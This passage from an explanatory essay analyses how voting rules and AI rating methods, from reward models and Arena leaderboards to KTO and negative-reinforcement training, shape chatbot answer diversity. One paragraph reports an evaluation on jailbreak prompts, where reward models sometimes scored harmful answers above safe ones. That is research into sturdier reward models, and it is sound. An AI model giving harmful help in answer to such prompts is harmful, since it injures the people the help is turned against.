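Requiring judges to approve a fixed number of competitors also gives mixed results. If every judge approves exactly two of five competitors, no arrangement is stable. *Electoral Equilibria under Scoring Voting Rules* (Cahan and Slinko, 2011) shows that with nine competitors and two approvals per judge, three groups of three can settle at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. It also gives an example with six competitors, where first to sixth place earn 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 points. Q* is 7/12, so all six can share a position near the middle, but they can also split into two groups of three, for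 instance at 0.4 and 0.6. A Q* above 1/2 therefore makes convergence possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Under the Borda count, the median is the only stable outcome. The clean switch at c = 1 occurs under the rule with one positive and one negative vote. Cahan and Slinko wrote in 2016 that nobody had used this rule in practice. Their results are proofs about how competitors would behave, and there are no elections to check them against.

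### When the assumptions fail

Cahan and Slinko assume that judges are evenly spread, rank every competitor and vote sincerely. They also assume a fixed number of competitors, each of whom wants the highest possible score.

When c is 1 or more, both proofs still hold for unevenly spread judges if positions are replaced by percentiles, because they work by counting the judges on either side of a point. Four competitors at c = 2 could share any position between the 41.7th and 58.3rd percentiles of judges' ideal points. In the divided population from earlier, with 60 raters near 0.8 and 40 near 0.2, five chatbots at c = 3 could all settle at 0.5, which is nobody's ideal point. At c = 1 they would have to be at the median, near 0.8.

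For c below 1, the outcome depends heavily on how judges' ideal points are spread. If they bunch around a single peak, four competitors have no equilibrium, as in the first-choice contest. The two pairs would leave a gap between them where judges are densest, and one competitor could gain by moving into it. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the competitors would then keep moving instead of settling into the pairs shown in the table.

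A full ranking forces judges to put something last even if they like everything on offer. Suppose instead that each judge gives 1 point to every chatbot within a certain distance of their ideal point and deducts $c$ points from all the others. A chatbot that satisfies a share $p$ of judges then scores $(1+c)p - c$, whatever its rivals do. Every developer therefore aims to satisfy as many judges as possible, and the best position is the same whatever the size of the penalty. Developers may still converge, but only because they share this aim.

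The number of competitors can also depend on the voting rule. Dellis and Oak studied elections in which people decide whether to stand. They found that when voters have several votes, candidates can form more than one cluster, and that these outcomes are more polarised than those under plurality voting. So a rule that makes a fixed set of competitors converge might also change who competes.

#### Strategic judges

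Judges who want to influence the result might not vote sincerely. Myerson argues that they should save their votes for competitors who could be in a close race. This weakens outsiders under plurality voting, because their supporters switch to someone with a better chance. Under anti-plurality voting, where each judge votes against one competitor, outsiders gain because nobody wants to waste a negative vote on them, and eventually every competitor could have a chance of winning. Myerson's argument is informal and still needs a rigorous model.

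*The Optimal Ballot Structure for Double-Member Districts* (Gregor, 2013) analyses such a model with four candidates, a strong one and a weak one on each side of politics. In an election with one winner, each voter has one positive and one negative vote. If voters support their own side's strong candidate and oppose the other side's, the votes cancel in an even contest and both strong candidates score zero. The weak candidates, who received no votes of either kind, also score zero, so one of them could win. Gregor found that this way of voting is stable only if voters care at most twice as much about policy as about quality.

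He mainly studied a "2+1" rule for electing two people, which the Czech financier Karel Janeček had proposed in 2012. Each voter has two positive votes and one negative vote. Suppose that 55 voters are on the right and 45 on the left, and that each side has one strong and one weak candidate. If voters care at most three times as much about policy as about quality, they can support both of their own side's candidates and oppose the weaker one on the other side. The strong candidates then score 55 and 45, the weak ones score 10 and −10, and both strong candidates win.

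With two positive votes and no negative vote, the right would win both seats. The same happens if voters can approve and disapprove of as many candidates as they like, because they approve of their whole side and disapprove of the other. So a negative vote helps voters choose on quality only if they have so few votes that they must be selective. Gregor kept the candidates' positions fixed, so his results don't show whether candidates would move closer together under the 2+1 rule.

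#### Polarised judges

In *Electoral Methods and Political Polarization*, Barbaro (2024) also kept positions fixed, but used sincere voters and three candidates. One large group ranked candidate A first, another large group ranked A last, and a smaller group of moderates could rank A anywhere. Barbaro checked which voting rules let A, the polarising candidate, win.

In one of his cases, 42% of voters rank the candidates A, C, B, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 23% rank them C, B, A. Under plurality voting, A wins with 42%, although 58% of voters put A last. If last-place votes carry a penalty weight of c, A's score falls to 0.42 − 0.58c. C's score stays at 0.23 because nobody puts C last, so C wins once c is greater than about 0.33.

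Other cases need a much larger penalty. If the moderates instead rank the candidates A, B, C, then 65% of voters put A first and none put C first. C still wins if the penalty c is above about 5.4, because only 23% put C last. So a penalty large enough to stop every polarising candidate can also defeat one that most voters rank first.

Barbaro identified eight possible patterns of rankings. Anti-plurality voting kept polarising candidates from winning in all eight. The Borda count did so in four, and in the other four its result depended on the sizes of the groups. Plurality voting reliably kept polarising candidates from winning in only one.

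Approval voting had no consistent effect. It gives the same result as plurality voting if everyone approves one of the three candidates, and as anti-plurality voting if everyone approves two. Evidence from real voters is somewhat more favourable. Barbaro cites an experiment by Laslier and Van der Straeten during the 2002 French presidential election, in which the far-right candidate did significantly worse under approval voting than under plurality voting.

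## Which voting rules do AI rating schemes resemble?

Raters rarely rank every chatbot, but the method a developer or leaderboard uses to combine their judgements can still work like a voting rule, even if nobody chose it as one.

### Reward models and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to many people's pairwise choices ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. They define an answer's Borda count as its average win rate against the other answers in the pool. This gives the same order as counting points, because a judge who ranks an answer above three others gives it 3 points and would also pick it in three comparisons.

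The result follows from how developers fit rewards. They adjust the rewards until the Bradley-Terry formula matches raters' picks as closely as possible. If an answer wins more often than its reward predicts, raising the reward improves the match. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins therefore equal its actual wins (leaving out a small term that stops rewards from growing without limit):

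$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a, b)$$

Here $p(a, b)$ is the share of raters who pick answer $a$ over answer $b$. The left side grows with $r_a$, so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that the reward model can give each answer any reward.

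An answer that a majority prefers to every alternative can fail to get the highest reward. Suppose the pool contains three answers and the population is divided as before, with 60% of raters at 0.8 and 40% at 0.2.

| Answer's position | Against 0 | Against 0.35 | Against 0.8 | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 100% | – | 40% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 60% | – | 60% |

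The answer at 0.8 beats each of the other two head to head, but the answer at 0.35 gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to the one at 0. If an answer at 1 replaces the one at 0, the average win rates become 80% for the answer at 0.8 and 40% for the one at 0.35. So a third answer that few people want can determine which of the other two gets the higher reward.

Pairwise choices also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. The reward model therefore learns to favour answers that leave the grant out. Reading about it is only a small nuisance to most users, but it could decide whether a poorer student can afford to go. Averaging users' numerical scores would favour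 including it. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order of those averages from pairwise choices alone, however many there are.

Strong feelings in favour of an answer also count for less. In one of the paper's simulations, answers lie between 0 and 1, and an answer below 0.8 is worth its own position to everyone. An answer above 0.8 is worth twice its position in half of the judgements and nothing in the other half, so its average value still equals its position. But an answer just below 0.8 wins about 90% of its comparisons, and one just above wins about 45%. The fitted rewards closely followed these win rates, so they were higher for the safe answer than for a divisive one with about the same average value.

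### Whose answers do raters compare?

The Borda count has a threshold of diversity, Q*, of 1/2, and on a line its only stable outcome has every competitor at the median. Reward models could push rival developers together in this way if developers trained on comparisons between rivals' answers. PRISM, which includes many models, comes close to this. But raters usually compare answers from the developer's own model, so a rival's move doesn't affect the rewards.

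Developers could still arrive at the median separately. Suppose a model's answers all fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and its raters are the same divided population. Raters at 0.8 pick the warmer of any two answers and raters at 0.2 pick the terser. The warmest answer wins 60% of its comparisons and gets the highest reward, so training makes the model warmer. If the developer keeps collecting new comparisons and retraining, the model moves towards 0.8 and stops there, because every rater would dislike a still warmer model. With this narrow range of answers, repeated training leads to the majority's position, whereas the wide range in the table favoured a compromise at 0.35.

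Real reward models also violate the proof's other assumptions. They learn from limited data and estimate rewards for new answers from their similarity to rated ones. The reward for an answer much warmer than any raters have seen is a guess, and the Borda result can't be used to judge its accuracy.

A developer can make a reward model more sensitive to dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of rewards for each answer, then scored the answer by the 1st percentile of that range. An answer that some raters love and others hate scores badly under this method, much as it would under a worst-punishing voting rule.

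They tested it on data in which half of the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness. On "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. The more cautious of two new versions did so 13.4% of the time. On ordinary prompts, the cautious version picked the more helpful answer 66.2% of the time, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The disagreement in this data came from two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would work when raters differ in taste. It also tested only the reward models, without training chatbots on them.

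### How Arena counts votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, compares rival models directly and matches the conditions of the Borda proof more closely than reward models do. The site shows some pairs more often than others, but Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's probability of appearing, so the scores estimate what would happen if every pair met equally often. Each model also has its own score, which can take any value. The ranking should therefore be close to a ranking by average win rate against all the other models on the site.

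LMArena, as the platform was called when it released its current ranking code, kept the Bradley-Terry model and added a reweighting step for models with few votes. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people compare games that AI coding systems built, also uses the Bradley-Terry model and reports scores as expected win rates against an average opponent.

The Borda threshold implies that a lone warm model among terse ones rises in the ranking only if more than half of raters prefer warmth. Developers have reason to care about these votes. Arena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

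Arena can weaken developers' incentive to favour particular traits. For its style-controlled leaderboards, it estimates how much features such as the number of list items affect votes and adjusts the scores accordingly. A developer then gains less by adding lists to a model's answers. Arena could in principle adjust for warmth too, but it would first need to measure it.

Models that converge on warmth can still get very different numbers of votes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry scores implied. For different models from the same developer, the figure was 1.12. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. A developer could therefore match a rival's manner and compete on those details.

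#### Does a joint rejection cost anything?

On Arena, a vote of "both are bad" can count as no more than a tie. *RSI Arena* (2026), a smaller project that fits its ratings the way Arena's leaderboard does, counts both ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each model. *3D GameDev Arena* does the same. If Arena does too, two excellent answers that tie have the same effect on the scores as two terrible answers that voters reject.

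A joint rejection then leaves two equal scores unchanged and brings unequal scores slightly closer together. For example, a model with a 100-point lead on Arena's scale should win 64% of the votes against its rival. A joint rejection gives each model half a win, which is 0.14 less than expected for the leader and 0.14 more for its rival, so the leader's score falls a little and the rival's rises by the same amount.

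*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters rejected both answers 17.1% of the time, and they became harder to satisfy. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it rose even among votes from the same internet address. But in 2024 there was no trend in how often the stronger model won when voters chose a winner.

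Voters may have rejected answers for being wrong, so the 17.1% doesn't measure dislike of a model's manner. Still, how a leaderboard scores "both are bad" votes could affect whether models differ. Suppose ten models are all warm, 60% of raters want warmth, and the other 40% press "both are bad" whenever they see two warm answers. One developer considers making its model terse. When comparing a terse model with a warm one, all raters pick the kind they prefer.

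| Value of "both are bad" to each model | Average score if all ten are warm | Score of a lone terse model |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Minus half a win | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If a joint rejection counts as half a win, the developer does better by staying warm. If it counts for nothing, the developer does better by switching to terse answers whenever more than a third of raters want them. A penalty here encourages models to differ, because a rater who rejects two warm answers penalises both in full, rather than casting a single negative vote.

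Arena has since added votes that don't let users reject both answers. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since May 2026 the rankings have included votes from ordinary one-to-one chats that the site occasionally turns into a comparison. Users can pick an answer or skip, and Arena discards the skips, so someone who dislikes both answers either picks one anyway or has no influence on the rankings.

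### Two populations with the same leaderboard

A ranking based on win rates can also hide the fact that none of the leading models suits a large group of people. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with six models, a to f, and two imaginary populations.

In one population, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. This could happen if the models ranged from warm to terse and users' preferences clustered at the two ends. In the other population, ten groups of equal size have varied rankings, but everyone puts f fourth. In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins every pairwise comparison by 60% to 40%, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models from a down to f in both.

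If users try only the top three models, everyone in the varied population will find their favourite, but 40% of users in the divided population will find only the three models they like least. As with torn and divided raters, we could tell these cases apart only from repeated choices by the same people.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called *local stability*. A leaderboard's top $k$ models meet it if, for every model outside the top $k$, no more than 1/$k$ of users prefer that model to all $k$. In the divided population, the top three models (a, b and c) fail this test because 40% of users prefer f to all three, which exceeds the limit of 33%. Moving f into the top three would fix the problem.

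They also designed a ranking method that asks each user to make several comparisons and uses earlier answers to help choose later pairs. Its proven guarantee is weak. For a chosen set of $k$ models, the share of users who prefer some excluded model could be as high as about 16/$k$. For a top ten, that bound is above 100%, so it sets no limit.

The method did better than Bradley-Terry in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't run it on existing Arena votes, because it has to choose which pairs users see. Instead, they took the 20 highest-ranked models in a set of about 140,000 votes. For each of the 20 largest categories of prompt, they simulated a group of users whose rankings varied around Arena's results for that category. When users within each group had very similar rankings, the Bradley-Terry order failed the test for the top four and top five models. With moderate variation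 it failed only for the top five, and with a lot of variation it passed at every cutoff. The new methods passed at every cutoff regardless of the variation.

The simulated groups differed in what they used chatbots for, such as coding or writing, rather than in how warm they wanted answers to be. The results show that the problem can arise with realistic rankings, but not how many of Arena's actual users it affects.

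If a leaderboard met this condition and its top ten models were all warm, a terse model that more than 10% of users preferred to all ten would have to enter the top ten. The same 10% threshold applies to ten competitors when each judge casts one positive vote, so developers would have more reason to serve a minority than they have under Bradley-Terry.

### Thumbs up or down on one answer

A thumbs up or down rates a single answer without comparing it to another. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 60% of raters have an ideal point of 0.2 and 40% have one of 0.8, so this time most people prefer terse answers. Raters press thumbs up if an answer is within 0.2 of their ideal point, thumbs down if it is more than 0.35 away, and nothing in between. A thumbs up adds 1 and a thumbs down subtracts the penalty weight c.

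A model at 0.2 pleases the 60% and annoys the 40%, so its average score is 0.6 − 0.4c. A model at 0.8 pleases the 40% and annoys the 60%, so it scores 0.4 − 0.6c. A model at 0.5 is 0.3 away from everyone, so nobody rates it and it scores 0.

| Penalty weight c | Score at 0.2 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.8 | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
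| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.2 or 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.5 |

Every developer does best at 0.2 if c is below 1.5, and at the centre if c is above 1.5. With a heavy penalty, they all choose a manner that no rater likes enough to approve of. The number and positions of competitors make no difference.

Because raters react in only three ways, some neighbouring positions have equal scores. Any position from 0 to 0.4 scores the same as 0.2, and any from 0.45 to 0.55 scores the same as 0.5. Developers could spread out a little within those ranges without lowering their scores. If raters were even slightly more likely to approve of answers closer to their ideal, 0.2 would become the single best position when the penalty is small.

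The size of the penalty matters here because raters can be indifferent. It made no difference in the earlier case where judges penalised every chatbot that didn't satisfy them.

Numerical scores can have a similar effect without a separate penalty weight. If these raters take marks off in proportion to an answer's distance from their ideal point, the highest average score is at 0.2, the median ideal point. If they take marks off in proportion to the square of the distance, answers far from a rater's ideal point lose many more marks, and the best position moves to 0.44, the average of the ideal points. This difference disappears if developers convert the scores into pairwise comparisons.

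Some leaderboards now measure one model's conduct at a time. Arena launched Agent Arena in June 2026 to rank models on longer tasks, using votes and other signals such as users' disapproval, retries and file downloads. One of its measures is how well a model follows users' corrections. Since September 2026 this measure has covered every turn that can be judged, and it penalises repeated corrections more heavily than a single correction that the model acts on immediately. The penalty doesn't depend on another model's answer to the same request.

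When raters score answers singly, developers with the same raters and the same penalty weight have the same best position, which depends on the weight, whereas when judges rank rivals against each other, the weight can affect whether developers share a position. Single-answer scoring can still lead developers to different positions if they weigh complaints differently. With the raters in the illustration, a developer using a penalty weight of 1 would choose 0.2, while one using a weight of 2 would choose the centre.

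## What does training on rewards and penalties do to one model's range of answers?

A chatbot can answer the same prompt in many ways because it picks its words partly at random, whereas the theory of competition so far gives each chatbot a single position. Preference training changes how often each answer appears, which can narrow the range of answers even if a developer has no rivals.

### How strongly training favours the winner

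If a developer trained a model purely to earn the highest reward, it would end up giving the top-scoring answer every time, however narrowly raters preferred it. Developers usually hold the model back by charging it for moving away from the version they started with. This charge has nothing to do with negative votes from raters. Training then tries to maximise

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

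The strength of the restraint is β (beta). The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each answer. The best possible result has an exact formula:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_j \pi_0(y_j)\, e^{r(y_j)/\beta}}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\pi(y)$ is its probability after training. The bottom of the fraction only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

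Suppose a model starts out giving the warm and the neutral interview answer equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the warm one. The warm answer's reward is then 0.41 higher than the neutral one's. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of the warm answer by $e^{0.41}$, or 1.5, so it appears 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so the warm answer appears 98% of the time, even though still only 60% of raters prefer it.

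The starting model matters too, as the table shows for the same raters.

| β | Warm answer starts at 50% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% | 37% |

A strong restraint preserves any variety in the starting model's answers, but it also keeps a lopsided model lopsided, even when the majority prefers otherwise.

Researchers sometimes set β far lower than this. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used 0.0001 in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for preference training with a reward model.) On the reward scale used here, that value would make the warm answer practically certain in every column. But reward models can use different scales, and training normally stops before it reaches the optimum, so β alone isn't enough to predict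 how much a model's range of answers will narrow.

The effect also compounds when training is repeated. In one of the set-ups that Wolf and colleagues tested, each round starts from the model that the previous round produced. If raters stay split 60 to 40 and every round reaches its optimum with β at 1, each round multiplies the odds of the warm answer by 1.5. The warm answer would appear 60% of the time after one round, 84% after four and 98% after ten, so ten gentle rounds would have the same effect as one aggressive round.

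### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the problem to the starting model. They call it *preference collapse* when a minority's preferences have almost no effect on the trained model's answers, and they argue that this can happen even with a perfect reward model and with β at 1. If the starting model almost never gives one of two answers, training will hardly change that, as in the last column of the table.

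Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided starting models are by having Meta's Llama-2-7B write two answers to each prompt and comparing the probabilities it gave them. One answer was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is part of the reason, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its word fragments. If each fragment has a 50% chance, an answer that is ten fragments longer is about a thousand times less likely.

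However, this test compares two exact texts, while a contested quality dimension describes kinds of answer. There might be a thousand ways to write a long, warm answer for every way to write a short, terse one. Each warm text would then be very unlikely, but the model could still give warm answers half of the time. So the test probably overstates how lopsided starting models are about warmth.

Xiao and colleagues' solution replaces the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a bonus for variety. At the optimum, an answer's probability then depends only on its reward, and a 60 to 40 split among raters becomes a 60 to 40 split among answers. The first version made a small model, OPT-1.3B, write near-gibberish, because meaningless text also counts as variety. They therefore limited the bonus to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model.

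With that change, the mismatch between the model's choices and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where 0 would be a perfect match. Both methods used the same reward models, so the training formula must be responsible for some of the mismatch, but much of it remained after the change.

If raters are divided, even a model that perfectly matched their pooled vote would still often answer people in the wrong manner.

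### Raters' liking for familiar text

Raters' own preferences could also narrow a model's range of answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people systematically favour text that feels typical. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar things more and tend to judge easily read statements as truer. If these habits affect ratings, training will favour conventional answers over equally good but unusual ones.

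To test this, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset that scores each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and uses two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to calculate how predictable each answer's wording was. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimated strength of this effect, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, each with a margin of 0.07.

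Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or in how well they fit the question. Some of the measured effect might therefore be a preference for better writing, which is also more predictable.

To see what a liking for typical text would do in training, suppose that an answer's reward is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its starting probability. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

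$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model tells two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time. If raters don't care about familiarity, γ is 1 and training doesn't change those shares. If γ is 2, the more common joke's share rises to 69%, and if γ is 5, it rises to 88%. A weaker restraint makes γ larger. The measured values of α can't be used directly in this formula, because the researchers measured predictability per word fragment and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Their data are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

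Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a reward model that predicts raters perfectly will reproduce their preference for conventional answers.

Preference collapse and familiarity affect different kinds of choice. When raters are split over warmth, the two answers get different rewards, and training with a small β exaggerates the difference. Familiarity matters most when raters would otherwise have no preference, and it then favours whichever manner was already most common. If rival developers' starting models have similar habits, familiarity could push them all towards the same answers, but a study of one model can't show whether it does.

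### Models before and after training

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models before and after training. They found that preference training made a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, and also its answers to different prompts, according to a summary by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

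Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, studied what they call conceptual diversity, or how much individuals differ in how they think about something. They tested five pairs of small open models, each with one model that had preference training and a counterpart that did not. In four of the pairs, the ratings came from automated raters.

In one task, the models named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". The researchers simulated 150 people by making the model's choices more random or by varying the prompt, for example with a description of someone's age, job and home town. They asked each simulated person twice. Among real people, two answers from the same person are usually closer than answers from two different people. The study's score is based on that gap, and humans averaged 15.8.

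The other task was to judge which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Researchers had estimated from people's answers that there was a 43% chance that the population held more than one concept of a given animal, and a 69% chance for a given politician.

No model came close to human diversity on these tasks, and the models with preference training were generally less diverse than their counterparts. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a narrow range of answers, though, because a model could name a wide range of colours and still score zero if all its simulated people varied in the same way. One counterpart was a plain base model, so that comparison also includes the effects of other training.

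#### Which stage removes the variety?

Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of variety through each stage of training. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developer publishes versions saved during training. They had 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model answer each prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to stories.

The "Think" training route produces a model that reasons at length before answering, and the "Instruct" route produces one that answers directly. Both routes have three stages. The model first imitates example answers, then trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally earns rewards for answers that a program can check. A third route, "RL-Zero", skips the first two stages. The table shows how variety of meaning changed, as a percentage of the base model's.

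| Route | Imitation | Preference pairs | Checkable rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Preference pairs clearly reduced variety in the Instruct model, but imitation reduced it more in both routes. Someone who simply compared a base model with a finished chatbot would therefore attribute too much of the loss to ratings. Preference pairs caused only a small loss in the Think route, but most of the variety had already gone by then, so this doesn't show that they are harmless.

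The example answers came from other language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4. Those models had their own earlier training, so imitating them might pass on some narrowing that ratings had already caused. The breadth of the examples also matters. The Think model learned from two models' answers. The Instruct model started from the Think model after its imitation stage, then learned from a wider set of answers and typically regained 40% of the lost variety.

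#### What kinds of variety fell?

The answers lost variety mainly in meaning. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated, the average difference between two answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The estimated number of truly different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

Variety of wording stayed the same or increased. When the Think model wrote stories, its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who looked only at wording could conclude that training had made the model more creative.

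The drop was less consistent for contradictions between answers, which became less common on most tasks but by differing amounts. On prompts from PRISM, many of which concern values and controversial topics, the Think model lost 78% of its variety of meaning, but its answers still contradicted each other. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was expressing several points of view or being inconsistent. The Instruct model's answers mostly stopped contradicting each other, which suggests that it had settled on one stance as well as one way of expressing it.

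These are the most relevant results for political slant, but none of the measures scores answers along a scale. Sixteen answers could become more alike in content and still range from terse to effusive. Researchers would need to score the warmth of each answer before and after training to find out whether training narrows that range.

Models can also have too much variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares the variety of models' answers with that of a target set, and finds that whether there is too much or too little depends on the model and the dataset. Further training on suitable examples can correct either problem. Reducing a base model's variety could therefore sometimes bring it closer to how much people really vary.

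### Giving good and bad answers separate weights

Training on pairwise choices rewards one answer and penalises the other, but some methods separate rewards from penalties. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, like a thumbs up or down. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

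KTO gives good answers a weight $\lambda_D$ and bad answers a weight $\lambda_U$ (for "desirable" and "undesirable"). Training tries to maximise the average of

$$\begin{aligned} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(\ell - z)\big) &\quad \text{for a good answer,} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z - \ell)\big) &\quad \text{for a bad one.} \end{aligned}$$

Here $\ell$ is the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become since the start of training, $z$ is a reference point based on how far the model has moved overall, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The value of a good answer rises as it becomes likelier, and the value of a bad answer rises as it becomes rarer. Both effects level off, so training stops changing an answer's probability once the answer is very likely or very rare.

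The ratio $\lambda_U/\lambda_D$ works like the penalty weight c in the voting models. Suppose a share $p$ of raters label an answer good and the rest label it bad. The two labels pull in opposite directions, and a short calculation shows that training makes the answer more likely only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

Suppose 60% of raters approve of warm answers and disapprove of terse ones, the other 40% do the reverse, and both kinds of answer get the same number of labels.

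| Penalty weight c | Warm answers | Terse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Pushed up | Pushed up |
| Between 0.67 and 1.5 | Pushed up | Pushed down |
| Above 1.5 | Pushed down | Pushed down |

Training with a light penalty favours both manners over anything less popular, but a heavy penalty discourages both and shifts the model towards answers that fewer people object to. The change happens at a penalty weight of 1.5, which is also where a middling position became best in the earlier example with thumbs up and down. So a penalty can change both the range of a model's answers and their average position.

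Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the good answers' total weight 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. If there are equal numbers of good and bad answers, c is between 0.67 and 1, so nearly the whole recommended range falls in the middle row. KTO would then usually favour the majority's manner and suppress the minority's. They suggest a heavier penalty for tasks where avoiding bad answers matters more, such as preventing toxic language.

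They also prove that when raters contradict each other, a model trained directly on pairs, the common method, can still favour the minority's answer at the optimum if it strongly favoured that answer at the start. This happened in the first table, where the warm answer rose only from 20% to 27% with β at 1. KTO with equal weights keeps pushing the model towards the majority's answer. They count this as an advantage, because contradictory ratings are often mistakes. But when raters disagree about taste, KTO can suppress a minority's preference more than training on pairs does.

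In their experiments, changing the weights affected models' accuracy. With the weight on bad answers fixed at 1, a model scored 52.6 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks when good answers had a weight of 1, and 30.5 when they had a weight of 0.5. Giving good answers more weight than bad ones also lowered the score, to about 45. The experiments didn't test how the weights affected variety.

### Training only on mistakes

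Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested rewards and penalties separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 7,500 problems and used a program to check its answers. One version learned only from its correct answers, which earned +1, and another only from its incorrect answers, which earned −1.

They then gave each version up to 256 attempts at new problems. The share of problems solved on the first attempt measures accuracy. The share solved at least once in 256 attempts depends more on variety, because a model that always tries the same approach gains little from extra attempts. The table shows results on one of three tests, a collection of competition problems called MATH.

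| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with a standard method (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with rewards counting a tenth as much | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training on rewards alone improved accuracy but left the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Training on penalties alone improved accuracy about as much without this loss. The spread of the model's choices, measured directly, dropped quickly with rewards alone but stayed near its original level with penalties alone.

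The pattern was similar on the other two tests, though one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. The version trained on penalties solved 53.3% of these in 256 attempts, compared with 46.7% before training, a difference of two problems.

#### Why would a penalty preserve variety?

The chances of a correct and an incorrect answer add up to 1, so raising one is the same as lowering the other. With unlimited samples and small enough steps, rewarding correct answers and penalising incorrect ones would therefore be identical. The difference has to come from training in practice, where the model produces only eight answers to each problem at a time.

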